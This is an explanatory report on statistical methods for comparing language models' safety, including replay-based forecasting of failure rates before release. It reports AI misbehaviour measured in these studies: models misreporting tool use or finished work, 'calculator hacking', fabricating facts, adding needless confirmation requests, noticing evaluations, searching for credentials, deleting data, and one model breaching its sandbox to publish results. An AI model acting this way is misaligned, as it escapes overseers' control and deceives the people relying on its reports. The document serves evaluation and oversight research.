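In the earlier table, the candidate alone was unsafe on 21 prefixes and the original alone on 3. McNemar's test uses only these 24 discordant cases. If the two models had the same unsafe rate, each discordant case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3 is

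p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0003,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 24 tosses. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

This exact version of the test is safer than the usual approximation, and the difference can matter in close cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models on 10,042 questions and got p = 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test, on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala also found that, across 40 pairs of models, a formula that ignores the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. In the wholesaler's table the ratio is smaller, about 1.4, because the two models' failures overlap less.

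With one response per prefix, the test shows that the candidate fails more often on average, but not which messages it handles worse. In the example with 2% risky prefixes, the candidate is more likely to fail on all 40, including any where it happened to respond safely and the original did not. Two runs of the original would also differ, with about 6 prefixes getting a safe response first and an unsafe one second, and about 6 the reverse. A tester who reports 21 regressions should therefore compare them with the roughly 6 that a control replay would show. To find out which regressions are real, the tester can run both models perhaps 20 more times on the prefixes where their results differed and count only the new responses.

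*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a small p-value from single runs can't establish that two systems differ, because "one run is one draw". That seems too strict for a single-step replay. Each of the 2,000 prefixes gets its own independent response, so the test already accounts for randomness in word choice. The argument still applies to anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a provider's update, a server fault or a shared memory file. Repeating part of the replay on other days would help detect such effects.

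### Messages from the same sender

McNemar's test also assumes that the prefixes are independent, which is rarely true of a mailbox. Suppose the candidate's 21 extra failures all came from four suppliers, and the original's 3 came from two others. Counting each supplier once changes the comparison from 21 against 3 to 4 against 2, and p rises from 0.0003 to 0.69. The candidate may only have trouble with one supplier's unusual invoices.

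If each supplier contributes m prefixes and the results within a supplier have a correlation of r, the variance increases by the design effect,

1 + r(m − 1).

With five prefixes per supplier and a within-supplier correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 2,000 prefixes from 400 suppliers contain about as much information as 909 independent ones.

To calculate the clustered standard error, let Dᵢ be the difference between the two models' results on prefix i, and D̄ the average of these differences. The tester adds up Dᵢ − D̄ within each supplier, squares each supplier's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. The tester can instead resample whole suppliers at random many times and measure how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this method. Repeated responses to one prefix belong in the same cluster.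 *GYROval* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters.

For attacks, grouping emails by sender may not be enough. If twenty people copy the same trick from a forum, their emails test only one trick, so the tester should group them by attack family. When Kotawala treated 12,032 benchmark questions as independent, 4 of 9 comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard had too little data to settle them. Grouping the questions by subject raised that to 6, but this second figure is uncertain because there were only 14 subjects.

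### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the wholesaler had replayed only 200 prefixes, and the candidate alone was unsafe on 3, the original alone on 1, and both on none. McNemar's test gives p = 0.63, so a supplier could report no significant difference. Yet the candidate failed three times as often, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to +3 percentage points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant p-value is consistent both with two methods being equivalent and with a test that was too small. Canale and Soulis found no significant difference in any of their 78 comparisons between models, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their intervals extended about 10 points on either side, so they don't conclude that the models are equal.

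The firm can conclude that the candidate is acceptable only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the candidate's extra unsafe rate is below the margin the firm chose beforehand. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this rule for non-inferiority. With a margin of 0.5 points, the candidate fails in the 2,000-prefix table, where its extra unsafe rate is above the margin and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 points even if every prefix is independent. It would also have failed in the 200-prefix test, where the upper end was 3 points, despite the reassuring p-value.

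These intervals assume that the average difference roughly follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The assumption can also fail in much larger tests if only a handful of responses are unsafe, and an exact or Bayesian interval is then more reliable.

### When no failures appear

If the true failure rate is θ, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

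(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Irarrázaval's email agent Fiu leaked nothing in about 6,000 emails. If the emails were independent, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05% per email. At that rate, an agent receiving 100 such emails a day would leak its secret about once every 20 days.

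But many of the emails came from the same people, so the roughly 2,000 senders are a more reasonable unit. Counting senders gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the chance that a sender succeeds with at least one of their emails. Even this bound may be too low, because Fiu's memory and its batches linked emails from different senders. If the whole contest counted as a single trial, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 95%, which is almost no information. The right bound is probably somewhere between 0.15% and 95%, but the data aren't enough to determine where.

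The 0.05% and 0.15% bounds don't apply to new attackers, because both assume that future emails resemble a random sample from the same crowd, mostly curious amateurs from one forum. Even if only one possible email in a million would work, a skilled attacker who finds it can send it every time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, similarly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour rather than recording only a pass or a fail. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to warn of a problem,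 but not to compare two fairly similar models.

Angell and colleagues make rare failures more common and then correct for having done so. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, q, and sample responses x₁ … x_k from it. With h(x) = 1 for a harmful response, they estimate the normal model p's failure probability as

(1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) × p(x_k)/q(x_k)].

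The ratio p/q works like the weights that Bottou and colleagues put on logged outcomes. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the normal model, but repeatedly shift computation towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so the wholesaler could use them on an open model running on its own machines, but not on the hosted model in the comparison.

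### How many prefixes to replay

Kotawala gives a formula for the number of prefixes needed to detect a difference between two models. For non-inferiority, what matters is the distance between the margin δ and the true difference Δ. To have an 80% chance of passing an acceptable candidate, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (δ − Δ)²,

where σ² is the variance of the paired difference for a single prefix.

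Suppose the candidate is as safe as the original, both models respond unsafely 20% of the time on the risky 2% of prefixes, and the tester gets one response per prefix from each model. Then Δ = 0 and σ² = 0.0064. The last column uses the earlier example's cost of about 6.4 cents per prefix on Fable 5.2, without caching or batch discounts.

| Margin (percentage points) | Independent prefixes | Prefixes with a design effect of 2.2 | Cost of the control replay |
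|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 500 | 1,100 | $70 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 4,400 | $280 |
| 0.2 | 12,600 | 27,600 | $1,800 |
| 0.1 | 50,200 | 110,500 | $7,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prefixes needed. A 1-point margin needs fewer prefixes but is too wide when the original model's unsafe rate is 0.4%. If the candidate's true unsafe rate is 0.2 points higher than the original's, the 0.5-point margin needs about 6,600 independent prefixes instead of 2,000.

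Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer here. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools, which are meant for unpaired tests, give half the correct sample size if the user makes the usual adjustment for pairing.

The number of suppliers may also limit the wholesaler's precision before its budget does. With a correlation of 0.3 within each supplier, replaying more messages from the same 400 suppliers can never provide more information than about 1,300 (400/0.3) independent prefixes. That is enough for a margin of 1 point but not for half a point.

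## How well replay predicts behaviour after release

A replay with enough prefixes gives a precise estimate, but it can still be wrong about live use because the test setup may differ from the real one or the new model may receive different messages. To check, a tester has to record the replayed rates, release the model and measure again on real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI, using a method they call deployment simulation. Their study, which the company announced in June 2026, is the main evidence on how well replay predicts behaviour after release.

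### The forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering, of four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast each release, the study used single-step replays, in which the next model responded to randomly sampled prefixes from the current model's traffic. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 responding to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The share of those responses with a given failure, r(5.4 → 5.2), is the forecast of r(5.4), the rate of that failure after GPT-5.4's release.

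The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, or reinforcing a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. GPT-5 graded each final response, using the same fixed prompts before and after release. The study therefore tests whether replay predicts how many failures GPT-5 counts. If GPT-5 wrongly flags the same share of responses in both settings, the forecasts will still look accurate.

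Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, and the ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They analyse the second set, which they couldn't have fitted to the results but didn't finish until after the release.

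Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The scores cover nine of the content categories and aren't rates, so the researchers fitted a line for each category,

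log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is its failure rate in real use. Each line rests on only three earlier models. The second method assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one did.

### Direction of change

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a content failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. These cases come from all three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4. Replay predicted all four of those correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two.

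Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. The failure rate on the difficult extremism prompts didn't change between models, so the prompts predicted no change, although the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Any fixed set of hard cases has this weakness, because it can't register further changes once models stop failing on it.

Replay had no advantage over the difficult prompts on the 14 small changes. It predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts did so 9 times, both about as well as a coin toss. Replay got the direction wrong for only one large change. It predicted that the rate of sexual content in GPT-5.2 would fall by about a third, but the actual rate rose by two thirds.

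### Size of the rates

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a failure with a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a log scale was 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will score highly. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

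The registered test was harder to pass. For a forecast p and a sample of N responses containing K failures, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lowest on average when p equals the true rate. Replay had a lower penalty than the previous model's rate on 11 of 20 failure types, but its average penalty wasn't lower (p = 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the claim that replay beats assuming no change.

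Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses, show how mixed the picture is:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

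Replay predicted the rate of lying about tools very well. That rate tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed. Replay did much worse on calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate rose, and the forecast was 21 times too low. The largest error from assuming no change was about fivefold.

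Replay was more likely to outperform the previous model's failure rate as a predictor of the new model's rate when the two rates differed more. Measured by the ratio between predicted and real rates, replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 failure types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. The previous model's rate comes from live traffic, so it has no simulation error and is hard to beat when the two models behave alike.

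The overall result also depends heavily on the fabricated-facts category, because the penalty gives common failures more weight. Without that category, replay's total penalty would have been lower than the baseline's. A clerical error in the same category had earlier made replay look better, because the registration listed GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

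The comparison with the difficult prompts also weakened after the team corrected a mistake in its baseline calculation. Replay had the lower penalty on 6 of 9 content categories (p = 0.047), down from 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) before the correction. Williams and colleagues found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, so they say readers shouldn't treat the final figure as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

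A forecast can miss because the old model's prefixes differ from those the new model will receive, or because the replay setup differs from the live product. After GPT-5.4's release, the team could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

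The first factor is the prefix error, since the model and the setup are the same and only the source of the prefixes changes. The second is the environment error, which a control replay measures. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are sizeable.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. A perfect replay setup would have left only the prefix error, which was at most about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, where the total error was 21-fold, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8.

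Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from what serves live users, a mismatch they have since fixed. They don't trace the calculator error to a specific fault. But it can occur only when the model has a browser tool and chooses to use it, so a small difference in how the replay presented the tool could have removed most cases. Prefixes probably mattered less because people ask ChatGPT for much the same things from one version to the next. Tools that depend on outside data are a harder problem, which the team built the tool simulator described earlier to address.

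A control replay run before the release can reveal some of this error. In the replays, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, against 56.0 in real use, so the setup was missing about a third of it. The natural correction is to multiply the old model's real rate by the change between the two replays:

56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) ≈ 54.

The corrected forecast is much closer to the real figure of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5 is. But the correction isn't reliable. It improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged across all nine content categories with published figures for GPT-5.4. It works only if the setup distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor.

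For most failure types, the real rate also varied more from week to week under a single model than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled prefixes from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but they now think sampling only the most recent traffic might have worked better. A firm with six months of logs should at least check whether sampling only the last month changes the result.

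### Failures nobody was looking for

Replay can forecast a failure only if the failure has already been defined and there is a grader to detect it. To find new kinds of failure, the team had an automated auditor search the replayed responses for misconduct that wasn't on their list. A retrospective run showed that the auditor would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. The team knows of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so the auditor has been shown to work on only one new failure, which was fairly common.

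For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. To work out what that rules out, Williams and colleagues assume that at most 10 new kinds of failure exist and that the auditor notices every kind that appears at least 10 times. They then look for the smallest rate θ* at which a kind would have no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times (a total error of 5% shared among 10 kinds):

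P(Binomial(700,000, θ*) < 10) ≤ 0.005.

At a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average. So if the assumptions hold, any new failure with a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 or higher would have been detected.

The weakest assumption is the one about the auditor. If it noticed a new pattern only after 100 examples, the threshold would rise to about 18 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. It applies to the audit of live traffic, which had a larger sample than the earlier deployments. OpenAI says replay can in practice measure known failures as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages.

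Most firms cannot reach these thresholds. With the wholesaler's 2,000 prefixes, the same rule gives a threshold of about 1%, more than twice the original model's overall unsafe rate of 0.4%. A person who read every response and could recognise a new problem from a single example would lower the threshold to about 0.26%. The wholesaler could still easily miss a failure that empties an account once in every thousand messages.

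### Whether the models noticed the test

Replay should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the messages are real. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each complete conversation as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% of the samples in six groups of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

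Second, they searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that somebody was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of tests for scheming. Third, they looked for metagaming, or any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The rates were 0.12% in real use, 0.08% in replay and between 0.8% and 76% in the traditional tests.

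The replayed rates are slightly lower than the real ones on all three measures. A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests a reason, at least for replays without simulated tools. Models tend to mention evaluations when a tool throws an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and such surprises may be rarer in replay.

This is good evidence that replaying chat doesn't by itself reveal to the model that it is being tested. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own traffic, so the experiment didn't test whether another model's earlier responses would reveal this. It also used chat rather than long runs with tools, where later results have been less reassuring.

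### Later system cards

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which compares a replay of the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same traffic to cancel out errors that affect both. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that misrepresentation of completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the significant changes could be due to chance.

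The card's control replay had median environment errors of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI didn't score its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because the replay software had changed too much for them to be comparable with the new measurements. Each improvement to the software therefore makes it harder to judge earlier forecasts and build a track record.

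For agents, the card has one rough comparison of replay predictions with real use. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions and graded the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude". The card doesn't give the two rates side by side. The replay also wasn't a pure forecast, because some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

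OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has more detailed agent results. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses at level 3 or above and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was worse on one type of misconduct, searching for credentials.

Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and in GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. OpenAI gives more weight to the discriminator test described earlier, in which the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown awareness, it still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better result,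 though awareness that a model doesn't write down might. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its reasoning.

An appendix to the card is the most relevant to the wholesaler's question because it covers GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra. On 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Sol with the previous generation, but a firm trying to save money would compare it with Astra. GPT-6 Sol's serious-flag rate was 0.083%, and Astra's was 0.063% on a slightly different set of tasks. Chance could easily produce that difference. The card reports no replay like this for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three.

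Old logs can miss behaviour that appears only in a newer model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different internal model, which could work unattended for very long periods. When employees began using it, it did things that none of the existing evaluations had revealed. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results on a public website, where earlier models had given up. Logs from those earlier models would end where they gave up, and a single next response from the new model wouldn't show that it would keep trying for an hour.

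OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved during live use, so the replay tested for known problems. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct during replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments.

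### Cheaper models and other providers

All these results come from OpenAI testing its own models. The four models in the main study were successive versions from one series, doing the same job for much the same users. Switching from a large hosted model to a small one, or to another company's model, is a bigger change than any the study covered.

Replay is in one respect more useful for a switch to a much smaller model, like the wholesaler's, than it was for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was a strong baseline. The wholesaler can't rely on that assumption, because it doesn't know whether the cheap model is as safe as the expensive one. Replay did best on failures whose rates changed a lot, and such a switch will probably produce more of these large changes.

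Prefix error may grow, though, because the handover experiments described earlier suggest that a small model's behaviour can depend heavily on which model wrote the previous steps. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

Environment error could be smaller or larger for the wholesaler than it was in OpenAI's study. The wholesaler can send its replays through the same harness and provider interface as its live mail, so it can avoid the mismatch that OpenAI suspects caused most of its trouble. But an email agent uses tools in almost every run, and the study's worst error involved a tool. The main forecasts used ChatGPT conversations and left out traffic from Codex and from businesses' own software, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well replay would work for agents like the wholesaler's.

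Grading is harder for a customer than for the model's developer. OpenAI's graders read the model's full reasoning when they check for misaligned behaviour. The "fabricated facts" category depends completely on that reasoning, because it covers cases where the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A customer who gets only a summary of the reasoning, or none, can't measure this failure in the same way. The wholesaler's main concerns are easier to grade, since a changed bank account or a misdirected invoice is visible in the tool call. OpenAI has also applied replay to public conversations, which outsiders can use.

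It is safer for the firm to reuse the study's procedure than to rely on its error figures. The firm would first grade the original model's logged responses and compare them with a control replay to estimate the environment error. It would then record a forecast for the candidate and give it a random share of live mail, with a person approving any action that could do damage. Finally, it would grade the candidate's proposed actions the same way it graded the replay.

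Suppose the forecast is 26 unsafe responses in 2,000, as in the earlier table, and the firm grades 2,000 live prefixes. If the forecast is right and the prefixes are independent, the difference between the forecast and live counts has a standard error of about 7 (the square root of 26 + 26). If the true rate were twice the forecast, the firm would see about 52 unsafe responses, too many to attribute to chance. If it were 1.5 times the forecast, which was the typical error in OpenAI's study, the firm would see about 39 and couldn't confidently rule out chance.

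## Comparing AI companies' models on public conversations

The wholesaler can send its own mail to any model, but an AI company that wants to know how a rival's model behaves with real users has no such log. Users' conversations are private, so companies can't share them with competitors and generally can't share them with academics or safety organisations. This means nobody else can repeat OpenAI's forecasts from its private traffic. Comparing several companies' models on the same real messages requires messages that anyone can download.

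### WildChat as common input

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free use of chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. They collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. A tester can use these as prefixes for single-step replays.

About 59% of the conversations have only one turn, so the prefix often contains no earlier response from another model. This removes one source of error, but it also makes the conversations a limited sample of what people now do with AI. Of 1,000 sampled opening prompts, 62% asked for help with writing and 7% were about coding.

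The users may not have been typical either. They needed no account, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of their messages as toxic, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset. A dataset with more toxic messages gives a model more chances to respond badly, so measured failure rates depend partly on which dataset the tester picks. This affects comparisons between models less, because every model gets the same messages.

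### Checking WildChat against real use

Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check whether failure rates on these old conversations predict those in current use. They replayed roughly 100,000 of the conversations through five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5 grade the responses for 19 kinds of failure. They compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

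For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that rates estimated from WildChat differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two to three years old. Individual estimates could be much further off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in either direction. If the WildChat estimate is 10 failures in 100,000 responses, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000.

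A buyer usually cares more about which model is better than about the exact failure rate, but the evidence on ranking is weaker. The rank correlation between the two orders of models, averaged over failure types, is 0.57, which is well above chance but leaves many errors. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

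The replay detected at least one new habit, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. The behaviour appeared about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though the WildChat conversations long predate the model. Old messages can therefore expose a new fault if they give the model an opportunity to show it.

These results all come from OpenAI's models continuing conversations that people had with earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well, and they encourage those companies to check against their own traffic.

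### Fifteen models from four companies

In the second part of their study, Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 made the open-ended misalignment judgement described earlier and gave a short justification and a description of any problem.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking of models with scores from Petri, an open-source audit tool from Anthropic that uses simulated conversations. One model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, a second model is tested, and a third grades the transcript. They took the scores from a chart in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*. Where the chart didn't label a point, they inferred which model it was from the release date.

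Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. If there were no ties, one model must have moved two places, and the two models it passed must each have moved one.

The agreement is odd, because Petri's scenarios are meant to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct, while many WildChat users wanted help with a story. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in ordinary chat may reflect a general tendency that also shapes its behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality and provide little evidence about rare, serious failures.

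Release dates could also account for some of the agreement. Leike's chart shows models improving considerably during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend on WildChat. If newer models do better on both tests, the tests will rank models from different dates similarly. A correlation of 0.973 is therefore much less useful than it looks to a firm choosing between a large and a small model released in the same month. The agreement also does not show that either ranking matches real use. Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect", but also the best measure of alignment available at the time.

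### The grader's employer and the missing reasoning

An OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models alongside their competitors. The grading was blind to which model wrote each response, but the grader may still have favoured responses that followed OpenAI's policies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it could have been "marking its own homework". They repeated the grading with o3 and got nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.971 and only 5 of 105 pairs reversed. The order therefore doesn't depend on one particular grader, but both graders could share a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

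In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of bias by swapping in a grader from another company. They graded agents' actions by majority vote among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For four of the models they tested, one of the three graders came from the same company, so they replaced that grader with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and graded 250 responses again. The share of responses labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which chance could explain. But the other two graders could outvote a biased one, so the result supports using mixed panels but doesn't show that a single OpenAI grader would be unbiased.

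Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. To measure the effect of this, Sheahan and Carroll regraded the WildChat responses from OpenAI's models using only the tool calls and final text. The average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. On the smaller group of models in the companion paper, it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling, as one would expect when the evidence of a model's doubts is in its reasoning.

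### Why chat is a poor substitute for agent logs

About 67% of the conversations in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Almost any model can answer a greeting safely, so these conversations lower every model's failure rate and make the models harder to tell apart.

A newer release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the data from before September 2024. It found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the dataset, apparently from activity that wasn't real conversation.

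The bigger weakness concerns agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six failure types they considered closest to agent work than for the other types. The six were misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty.

The finding that errors were 37 times larger in these six categories must come from a different calculation than the average error of 3.6 times across the eight misalignment categories. The six make up most of the eight, so errors that large would have pushed an ordinary average above 3.6. The larger number is probably an average of raw ratios, which a few failures that hardly ever appeared on WildChat could dominate. These categories still clearly did worse, because they also did significantly worse on a penalty that allows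 for small counts.

The real rates in that comparison came from ChatGPT, where long agent runs are uncommon. An email agent differs from WildChat more than ChatGPT does, so the error could well be larger. In the wholesaler's case, a model can't falsely report that it passed a bank request to a colleague if the conversation includes no bank request, colleague or tool for reaching one. A good WildChat score is evidence about how a model talks to people, so the firm shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust the model with supplier records.

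### Public logs of real agents

Researchers have since published large sets of agent runs, nearly all of them from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls, from developers who chose to log their coding agents publicly. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with another tool.

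By far the largest set comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 635,886 sessions that ran on GitHub's servers between May 2025 and September 2026, with prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. It includes failed sessions, which matters for safety tests because a set of successes would leave out many of the situations in which agents get into trouble. The average session with a log has 45.6 tool calls.

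Despite their size, these logs aren't easy to replay. The record of a session often omits the project's instruction file or the comment that started the work. Some of this appears in the log itself, but Richards and colleagues warn that it may be hard to extract. The name of the original model is missing for 25.3% of sessions, and nearly all the runs come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent. Some other datasets can't be replayed at all. TraceLab, for example, was released with the prompts, tool inputs and agent output removed.

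### Replaying agent runs across companies

Shang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 20 models. They started from 157 recorded runs in R-Judge in which an ordinary request became risky without any attacker. They cut each run just after the danger appeared or just before the agent acted on it, then made edited versions that changed one thing at a time, such as how many people the action affected. Each model wrote only the next step for 1,249 of these shortened runs.

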